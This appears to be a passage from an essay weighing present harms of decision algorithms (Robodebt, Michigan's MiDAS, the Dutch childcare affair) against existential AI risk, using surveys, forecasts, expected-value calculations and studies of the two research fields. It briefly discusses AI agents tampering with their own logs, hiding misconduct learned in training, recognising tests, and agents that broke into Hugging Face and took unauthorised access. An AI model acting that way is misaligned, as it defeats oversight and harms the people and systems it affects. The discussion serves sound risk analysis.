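A developer can also run thousands of identical copies of a model, whereas a company can't duplicate a brilliant team. The copies may cooperate more easily than employees do, because they have the same goals and don't compete for promotion. But copying also helps people correct the model, since a fault they find in one copy is probably in all the others, and they may be able to fix it everywhere at once.

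AI is most like an organisation in its dependence on people. Companies need employees and customers, and today's AI systems still need people to keep them running. The reassuring row of the table may therefore be roughly right for current systems, but AI will become less like an organisation as it takes over more of this work. Kulveit and colleagues expect this change to make companies and governments harder to correct too.

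The comparison with corporations gives a good reason to reject the simple argument that bad goals lead to extinction, but much less reason to reject the fuller argument about an agent that can act faster than people, copy itself and operate without them. Whether the comparison lowers existential concern overall depends on how quickly these differences between AI and corporations grow, which we can't learn from the history of corporations.

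### Borrowing remedies from institutions

The comparison is useful for thinking about remedies, even if it provides little evidence about the size of the risk. People have spent a long time working out how to delegate to someone they don't fully trust, and some of their methods could apply to AI.

O'Reilly wants governments to require all AI models above a certain level of power to be registered, as companies are, and to make current best practice mandatory, with regular disclosures and audits. Korinek and Balwit propose impact assessments modelled on the environmental assessments that governments require before a motorway or an airport is built. They would also tax some uses of AI that harm other people, ban the worst ones, and give people rights that they can enforce in court. Someone with an unfair loan score could then take legal action, a form of recourse that a better-specified objective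 could not provide.

They also suggest imposing rules directly on AI systems as well as on the companies that run them. A bank's bias was hard to show when individual loan officers made the decisions, but a regulator can run the same applications through an algorithm and compare the results. An unscrupulous bank would have less room to discriminate, even if its motives stayed the same.

However, many of these methods depend on features of human organisations that AI may lack. Purdue was eventually penalised for its misconduct, and the prospect of similar penalties can deter other companies because their managers fear losing money or going to prison. An AI agent may not be deterred by either, and penalties during training might only teach it to hide its misconduct.

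Companies deceive people too, as Purdue did, but a company that wants to hide something usually needs several employees to keep quiet. Investigators can read their emails and question them, and some may be willing to talk. If an AI agent has tampered with its own logs, investigators may have little evidence unless they have a separate record or can work out what was happening inside the model.

Using the same words for companies, scores and advanced AI can also hide differences in agency. Korinek and Balwit call anything an agent if describing it as pursuing goals is useful, and they acknowledge that this depends on context. A robot, for example, may be an agent while it is working but a piece of metal when someone recycles it. The definition is sensible for economists, who want to know how to delegate, but it can cover both a loan-scoring algorithm and a system that plans for months, and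 only the second could have a reason to seek power. A regulator who relied on this definition might audit both in the same way, and give the planning system a test that it could recognise as a test.

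## How the evidence for the two risks differs, and how to set priorities

Court records are a place to start measuring how much harm decision algorithms do. Governments have agreed to pay hundreds of millions of dollars to people wrongly accused because of automated systems, after inquiries that counted the victims and found out what went wrong. No such records exist for extinction by AI, so estimates of that risk have to rely on arguments, tests of existing systems and forecasts.

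### Systems that accused people of owing money

Australia's Robodebt scheme involved no machine learning. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover benefits overpaid from 2010 onwards. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry published by the financial regulator APRA, the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax records showed earnings over longer periods. The scheme assumed that the person had earned the average amount every fortnight.

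Suppose a woman works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and claims A$550 a fortnight for the other half. She earned nothing while claiming, so she owes nothing. Averaging turns her A$26,000 into A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, she seems to have been entitled to only A$125 a fortnight, and the department bills her for

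13 × (550 − 125) = A$5,525

Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady pay, but many people claim benefits precisely because their pay has stopped.

*Accountability and justice* estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a later government put the number of victims above 500,000.

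The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" (JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023). In the preface to its report, the commissioner described averaging without other evidence as "patently unreliable" (reprinted in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023).

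Compensation took longer. A 2021 settlement provided A$112 million, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. After an appeal, the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) had put the new settlement's total at A$548.5 million.

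Michigan's MiDAS, a $52 million computer system for detecting unemployment fraud, also followed fixed rules. The state introduced it after a recession left the unemployment agency owing the federal government $3.8 billion (University of Michigan, 2024). MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers' and treated many discrepancies as fraud. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* says the state later admitted that no human had double-checked the results and that the system had imposed large fines automatically.

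Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment fraud system produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and an initial state review found an error rate of 93%, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). The AI Incident Database gives a lower figure of about 40,000 people accused, with an error rate "as high as 93%". The sources don't agree on what the error rate covers, so multiplying either total by 93% would not give a reliable count of innocent people.

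In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the victims could receive damages (Michigan Public, 2022). The state then agreed to pay $20 million, which the attorney general called fair compensation (Michigan Attorney General, *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud*, 2022). Only about 8,100 people qualified, mainly because the settlement covered only people whose money the state had seized after a certain date. The settlement averages around $2,500 per person before legal fees.

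In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a machine learning model from 2013 onwards to score new applications for the risk of error or fraud. The model was trained on past applications, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores. Parents who had made a small mistake, or couldn't prove that they had paid their share of the costs, often had to repay the whole allowance, which for some came to tens of thousands of euros. An early estimate of about 26,000 affected parents proved too low. The government promised each victim at least €30,000.

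A parliamentary committee concluded in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had processed nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, and fined it €2.75 million.

The model contributed to this damage by influencing whom officials checked, but it was the rule about repaying everything that ruined people. If officials had chosen families by lottery, the selection would have been fairer, but the rule would still have ruined anyone they caught making a small mistake.

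These cases are about the strongest evidence of harm we could have. They are weaker evidence of how often decision algorithms go wrong, because they are the failures that lawyers, journalists and parliaments exposed. Nobody knows how many benefit systems work well or how many fail unnoticed, but researchers could find out by auditing a random sample of them.

### What the surveys asked

The largest survey about extinction comes from AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes the latest round, published in September 2026. The researchers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2023. They got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people they had invited by mistake. The replies date from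 December 2024, nearly two years before publication.

Respondents to the main question estimated how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across this question and two variants of it, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

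In the previous round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. The median answer to the same question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so the median has since doubled while the mean has hardly moved. One possible reason is that many people give round answers such as 5% or 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

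The low response rate is a more serious problem. The latest survey shows only that about 760 of the nearly 20,000 researchers invited put the risk at 10% or more. The people who didn't reply may be less worried, or may just have been busy. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies publish less than they used to.

A small poll shows how much it matters who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event on the subject at Harvard gave a median estimate between 40% and 60% before it began. They answered a slightly altered version of the question.

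Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics say that simply asking about extinction this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey's methods are.

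The Forecasting Research Institute takes a different approach. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a chosen panel of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers:

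| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These numbers aren't comparable with the 10% from AI Impacts, because a catastrophe could kill a billion people without ending humanity, and humanity could permanently lose control without mass deaths. The table shows how much the estimates depend on the speed of AI progress. Two experts could agree on what would happen under rapid progress and still give very different overall estimates because only one of them expects it.

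Some researchers at AI companies give much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Hinton thinks 10% within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate", but he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

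*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used the AI Impacts survey question word for word to get estimates from language models. The models were very likely trained on text about the surveys, so their estimates shouldn't make anyone more confident in the researchers' estimates.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Published in February, the report said that existing systems lacked the abilities this would take but were getting better at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also noted that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use. Five months later,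 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That should make us less comfortable about the abilities of existing systems, although OpenAI did regain control of the agents.

### Why there is no base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. Insurers can price fire cover because they know what share of houses burn down each year. No AI system has clearly been able to destroy humanity, so there is no record of how often such systems do it.

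There are formulas for events that have never happened. Laplace's rule of succession says that if something has failed to happen in *n* trials, the chance that it will happen in the next one is

1/(*n* + 2)

People have worked on AI for about 70 years. If each year counts as a trial, the chance that AI will destroy humanity next year is 1 in 72, or 1.4%. If we count all of the 300,000 years or so that our species has existed, it is about 1 in 300,000. Neither figure is any use, because none of those years was a trial of the kind that matters. (The record would also contain no extinctions however dangerous the past had been, since nobody would be left to keep it.)

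Looking for similar cases doesn't help much either, because the two sides disagree about which comparison is better. Some people compare advanced AI with earlier inventions, none of which killed everyone. Others compare it with the arrival of a more capable species, and point to the animals that humans have wiped out.

### What could still count as evidence

People can sometimes rule out a catastrophe without any past cases. Before the first nuclear test, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated how quickly such a reaction would lose energy and concluded that it would die out. They could do this because they understood the physics. AI researchers have no equally reliable way to predict what a trained system will do in a situation it has never encountered, so they have to rely on smaller pieces of evidence.

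An observation supports one view over another if it is more likely when that view is right. In terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if the danger is real) / P(observation if it isn't)

Someone who thinks the risk is 5% has odds of 1 to 19. Evidence that is three times as likely if the danger is real raises those odds to 3 to 19, or about 14%, while evidence that is three times as likely if it isn't real lowers them to 1 to 57, or a bit under 2%.

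It would be worrying if agents kept acquiring access they don't need after their developers had specifically trained them not to, or if companies couldn't shut down a misbehaving system quickly. It would be reassuring if researchers could read a system's goals from its internal workings and use them to predict its behaviour in new situations, or if agents consistently passed up real opportunities to gain power when there were no signs of a test.

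Each observation is evidence about only some steps of Carlsmith's argument. The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that capable agents will take access nobody gave them. It is much weaker evidence about whether humanity could recover from a far worse failure, which is the subject of the fifth premise, the hardest one to test safely.

The rule about odds also implies that if catching a model in a lie raises the probability of danger, looking for a lie and not finding one must lower it, even if only slightly. People break this rule when they treat every misbehaving model as proof of danger and every well-behaved one as proof of deception.

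How well forecasters do on nearer questions will also provide some evidence. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 35% among members of the public. The experts also give even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If they do badly on questions like these, there will be less reason to trust their forecasts for 2100. Good results would add only a little trust, because skill at predicting regulation may not carry over to predicting the end of civilisation.

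### The arithmetic of a small reduction

Uncertain evidence doesn't settle what to work on, because a small chance of saving a lot of people can be worth more than a large chance of helping a few. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone, and some project would remove one ten-thousandth of that risk, taking it from 5% to 4.9995%. With 8 billion people alive, the project would save

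8,000,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.0001 = 40,000

lives in expectation. If the risk is 0.05% instead, the same project saves 400.

Saving 40,000 lives in expectation means here that the project has a 1 in 200,000 chance of saving everyone and will almost certainly make no difference. The calculation leaves out everyone who would be born later. Including them would make the number enormous, but 40,000 lives are a lot even if you don't care about the distant future.

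To compare this with work on decision algorithms, suppose the same money would pay for audits that were certain to prevent one failure the size of Robodebt. Most of the harm would be distress and lost money instead of death, so we need to convert it into years of healthy life. If being wrongly pursued for a debt is as bad as losing 0.05 years of healthy life, or about 18 days, then sparing 433,000 people is worth 21,650 years. That equals saving about 541 people who each have 40 years left.

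| Chance that AI kills everyone | Share of the risk the project removes | Lives saved in expectation | Compared with the audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 40,000 | 74 times as good |
| 0.05% | 1 in 10,000 | 400 | Slightly worse |
| 5% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 400 | Slightly worse |
| 0.05% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4 | Far worse |

The exchange rate and the effect of the audits are invented, so the table isn't evidence of which work is better. It does show that two people with the same moral views could reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about a probability or about how much a project helps.

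Putting the AI Impacts median of 10% in the first column would treat a permanent loss of control as if it killed everyone. The panel's forecasts are easier to use. A catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people would kill at least 800 million. The panel puts the chance of this by 2100 at 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress, so removing one ten-thousandth of the risk would save at least 8,000 lives in expectation in the first case and 1,600 in the second. Both are more than 541, but someone still has to show that a project can remove that much of the risk.

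### How much the work helps, and who else is doing it

Auditors of decision algorithms can find out whether their work has succeeded. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, measured how much of the hospital score's bias disappeared when they changed what the score predicted. Nobody can measure how much, if at all, a project on AI deception has reduced existential risk.

The project might even do harm, perhaps by making AI systems easier to sell before they are safe. If it has a 55% chance of reducing the risk and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected benefit falls by 90%, from 40,000 lives to 4,000.

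*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers some evidence about which risks experts think are fixable. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks, from familiar present harms to unprecedented ones, over several rounds. They thought that if things carried on as usual, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical precautions, they thought five would still exceed 10%: dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; environmental harm; inequality and unemployment; and the centralisation of power.

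The experts thought ordinary precautions would help a lot, and the five remaining risks don't all belong to one camp. But $100 billion in losses is far less severe than extinction, and the experts were giving opinions about what precautions would achieve, not measurements.

Work also tends to be more valuable where fewer people are doing it, because the first researchers can take the most promising projects. Suppose every doubling of a field's budget buys the same amount of progress. An extra $10 million then buys nearly ten times as much progress in a field that spends $100 million a year as in one that spends $1 billion. Someone who thinks existential risk is the bigger problem could still do more good by auditing benefit systems, if enough money had already gone into existential risk and hardly any into audits.

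It's hard to say which risk is more neglected, because it varies by task. AI companies have commercial reasons to stop their agents attacking other businesses, but weaker ones to study dangers that might never show up in a product. Public agencies have legal duties to the people they score, but Robodebt still ran for years after heavy public criticism. Someone choosing what to work on should ask who else would do that job, rather than rely on the total budget for "AI safety" or "AI ethics".

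### Debts to people already harmed

The calculation so far counts every life equally, whoever caused the danger. Most people don't judge morality by that alone. The Australian government took money from people who didn't owe it, and it has to compensate them even if the A$475 million could save more lives elsewhere. Similarly, a borrower has to repay a loan even if a malaria charity would make better use of the money.

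This duty falls mainly on whoever did the harm. It gives the Australian government a very strong reason to pay the victims of Robodebt and to check its other systems. A charitable foundation that had nothing to do with Robodebt might choose to help the victims, but it doesn't owe them compensation. A benefits office and a foundation could therefore have different priorities without either being wrong about the facts.

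Some philosophers also object to adding up small benefits to different people. On T. M. Scanlon's contractualist view, we should compare the complaints that individuals could make, one at a time. The project above lowers each person's chance of being killed by 1 in 200,000 if the risk from AI is 5%, and by 1 in 20 million if it is 0.05%. Someone who gets a false bill for A$4,000 seems to have a stronger complaint than someone who misses out on a 1 in 20 million reduction in their chance of being killed.

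One reply is that the same reasoning would count against speed limits, which also reduce each person's risk of death only slightly. We can't name the people a speed limit will save, but they are as real as anyone with a false debt. And the strong sympathy people feel for a victim with a name and a face is partly a bias, which charities exploit.

The reply rebuts the claim that only identifiable victims matter. It is a less convincing defence of the project, because a speed limit on a busy road will almost certainly save someone, whereas the project will almost certainly save nobody.

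### Distrusting small probabilities

In a story by Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will come back tomorrow with a fabulous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability Pascal gives to the mugger keeping his word, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make the deal look good. If multiplying probabilities by stakes means you have to give your wallet to anyone who makes a big enough promise, there is something wrong with the reasoning.

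One solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But a risk of 5%, or even 0.05% (1 in 2,000), is too large to ignore on these grounds, since many people buy insurance against less likely events.

It makes more sense to judge the whole effort, and then ask whether one more project is a good addition, than to apply the threshold to the project alone, as a critic might. The project has only a 1 in 200,000 chance of making the difference, so the threshold would reject it. But if 10,000 such projects each removed a different ten-thousandth of the risk, together they would remove all of it, and the threshold would still reject every one of them.

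The better objection is that the estimates are unreliable. If you compare many causes using rough guesses, the one that comes out on top is likely to be one where the guess was too high. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should therefore pull uncertain estimates back towards what is typical. Suppose that a good project at this price typically saves 500 lives, and the evidence for the 40,000 is so weak that the extra deserves only a tenth of its face value. The adjusted estimate is

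500 + 0.1 × (40,000 − 500) = 4,450

This large cut seems like the right way to account for the difference in evidence. The estimate for the audits should get a smaller adjustment, because court findings and debt records support it. Weak evidence is a reason to lower an estimate, but it doesn't justify setting it to zero. Whether existential risk still ranks higher depends on how large the adjustment should be, which nobody knows precisely either.

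### Waiting for an observed case

If people dealt with proven harms first and turned to extinction only after seeing a case of it, they would never act on extinction, however strong the other evidence became, because nobody would be left to act. Delay was possible with Robodebt, though it did harm. The government kept the scheme going for years after the warnings, but it eventually stopped it, and the courts could still order compensation for the people harmed.

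This removes the need for an observed case, but it doesn't show that the risk is high. You could say the same of any imaginary catastrophe, and we can't spend a fortune on each of them, so we need a positive reason to take a particular one seriously. For AI, the reasons are the argument about power-seeking, the results of tests and the behavior of real agents. They are enough to distinguish the risk from AI from the threat made by Pascal's mugger, who offers no evidence.

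The precautions can also do irreversible harm. If AI would speed up the discovery of a cure, people whom the cure could have saved would die during a long delay in AI development. So irreversibility is a stronger reason to do safety research, which people can stop if it proves unnecessary, than to halt AI development for decades.

Researchers disagree on how much to give up. AI Impacts asked them what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower pace and 29% the current pace, although 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

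## Do the two concerns compete for attention, or share methods and laws?

Work on one of these risks could make the other worse by taking attention or money from it. Critics have said this about work on existential risk since 2023, when leading researchers and executives signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial from that summer in which the journal Nature called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive" and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks". Richards and colleagues suggested that the distraction might happen because institutions have limited attention and people take cues from one another about where to direct it.

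Swoboda and colleagues examine four ways in which talk of extinction supposedly distracts from present harms. It is said to increase hype and investment, let executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, help companies steer discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it takes attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT probably explains both the investment and the worry about extinction.

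The total amount of attention isn't fixed either. Suppose newspapers print 100 stories about AI each month, 80 of them about present harms. If talk of extinction raises the total to 150 and cuts the share about present harms to 60%, those harms get 90 stories, up from 80. At that share, they would get fewer stories than before only if the total grew by less than a third. Newspapers can easily print more about AI, but a parliamentary committee can't add days to its calendar, so talk of extinction could distract the committee from present harms without reducing newspaper coverage of them.

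### What happened when people read about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about AI's present dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent across topics, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

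Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. After the first experiment, the researchers realised that this question mixed up two things, so they added separate ones about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The headlines about extinction changed the average ratings as follows:

| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
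|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

"Not significant" here means not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all were false, three or four would still look significant by chance at the usual 5% level.

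The headlines made people more worried about extinction, so participants had evidently paid attention to them. But the headlines did not consistently make anyone less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. People in all groups thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

The critics would predict a fall like the −0.42, which only just missed significance (corrected P = 0.051). The third experiment was larger and found a small change in the opposite direction. The plausible range for the true effect there, calculated from the P value, runs from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

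An experiment like this can't settle what happens in politics. Participants read five headlines once, and by 2024 the control group had probably seen a year of news about AI and extinction anyway. They could also rate both kinds of risk as very serious, which costs nothing. A legislator who gives an afternoon to one bill can't give it to another. (The first two experiments also asked people to rank the risks, but the researchers' test of distraction relies on the ratings.)

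Some readers have overstated the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

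### News, politics and money

Other evidence about attention is patchy, and most of it goes against the critics. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news coverage from 27 countries into six kinds of risk. Existential risk came fifth in amount of coverage, behind risks to society, legal rights, people's thinking and the safety of content, and ahead of environmental risk. Journalists might still have covered present harms more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

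Warnings about extinction may be a poor way to get attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They think warnings about extinction have failed to produce a lasting public movement. They work for campaign and policy organisations, so they were looking for effective messages. If they are right, people who worry about extinction have a reason to campaign on present harms, and their cause would benefit from the attention those harms attract, rather than the reverse.

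The critics' best political example is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to addressing bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues compare the AI summit to a climate summit that prioritises global warming over air pollution. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued just before the summit, did cover bias, fraud and lost jobs.

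Swoboda and colleagues also cite Google searches, which show steady or growing interest in AI ethics. From January 2022, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about AI and existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. Most other topics showed no clear relationship. This is weak evidence, because copyright covers far more than AI and ChatGPT made people search more for everything to do with AI.

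Funding is easier to measure than attention. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of news coverage about extinction risk from AI, it gave the group another $1.33 million over three years. It also renewed its support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, with $1.1 million over two years, up from $1 million over three.

Much larger sums followed. Ten foundations, including Ford, agreed to spend $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). The first grants totalled $18 million (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI*). On the other side, a single safety research organisation reported more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million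 in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

We can't tell from these figures which cause has more money, because Humanity AI also covers education and the arts, a pledge isn't the same as a grant, and FAR.AI is just one of many safety organisations. Not every funder supports only one cause. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI, and the foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 in grants for international talks between scientists on AI safety.

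So talk of extinction has not dried up funding for work on present harms, despite fears that it would. Foundations might still have given that work more money if they had never heard about extinction risk. To find out, someone would need to see which grants the foundations considered and turned down.

### Who writes papers with whom

Even if the two fields don't take money from each other, they could waste it by ignoring each other's work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in the two fields collaborate.

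Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and other venues between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to discard the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers. A paper counted as pure safety if all its matching terms came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They classified authors in the same way by combining the scores of their papers.

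One study found that 83.1% of co-authorship links were between researchers in the same camp. If the two camps were similar in size and authors chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about half.

However, 51% of the authors in this part of the study were mixed, and the 83.1% doesn't seem to take them into account. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' links were with other ethics researchers. All three percentages fit together if, for every 100 links within safety, there were 77 within ethics and 36 between the two:

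(100 + 77) / (100 + 77 + 36) = 83.1%

This sum has no separate category for mixed authors, who are the most likely to connect the fields. The researchers therefore appear to have either left them out or assigned each to one side.

Another of their measures makes the gap look smaller. They calculated the share of author pairs who were within five co-author links of each other. This was 16.9% for pairs with one author from each field, compared with an expected 21.5% if the field labels were random, but only 15.0% for pairs within ethics. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be within five links of a random safety researcher than of another random ethics researcher.

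The word lists are probably a weaker part of the method than the language model. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113. But those decisions were only about whether a paper belonged in the study. The word lists determined whether it counted as safety or ethics, and the safety list includes terms as general as "testing" and "validation". The lists also overlap, with "AI transparency" under safety and "transparency" under ethics.

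Researchers can also learn from each other without writing papers together. Heart surgeons rarely publish with cancer specialists, but both read research on hospital infections.

### Papers that ignore the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined what AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss. Kasirzadeh had already connected the two concerns in her work on accumulative risk. The pair collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Because AI safety has no equivalent conference, they gathered 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

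A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two questions. One was how far the paper engaged with the other field's positions, and the other was how far it combined the concerns of both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated 3 and 4 as high, which gave them four groups:

| Group | Engages with the other field | Combines both fields' concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
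| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. Another 21% and 34%, respectively, did mention it but still counted as disengaged, usually because they mentioned it only in passing. Disengagement isn't necessarily a refusal to talk, since a paper on measuring bias in loan scores may have no reason to discuss rogue agents.

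Open hostility was rare, appearing in 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers. Much of the quarrel takes place on social media and internet forums, which the study didn't cover.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the language model's scores by scoring 272 papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Agreement was not very good, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns. They then read the model's explanations wherever its scores differed from theirs, and changed their own scores when they found the explanations convincing. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these figures partly reflect how persuasive the explanations were.

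The sizes of the three small groups are also very sensitive to labeling mistakes. The researchers checked only 100 of the disengaged papers. If the model mislabeled 2% of all the disengaged papers, about 67 would belong in other groups, which is more than the whole bridging group. Most papers would still stay within their own field, but there might be twice as many attempts to connect the fields as the study found.

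### Methods that the fields share

The same study shows that researchers who rarely discuss each other's work often use related methods. This finding comes from classifying papers by hand, based mostly on their titles and abstracts.

| Method | In AI ethics | In AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Learning human values | Asking different groups of people what they value | Inferring what people want from their behaviour or feedback |
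| Interpretability | Explaining a decision to the people it affects | Finding out what happens inside a model, in order to monitor and control it |
| Auditing | Testing for bias and documenting data and models | Assessing risks and making a documented case that a system is safe |
| Adversarial robustness | Some recent work, for example on deepfakes | A large area of research on models that people try to trick |
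| Participatory design | The people affected help to shape the system | Almost absent |

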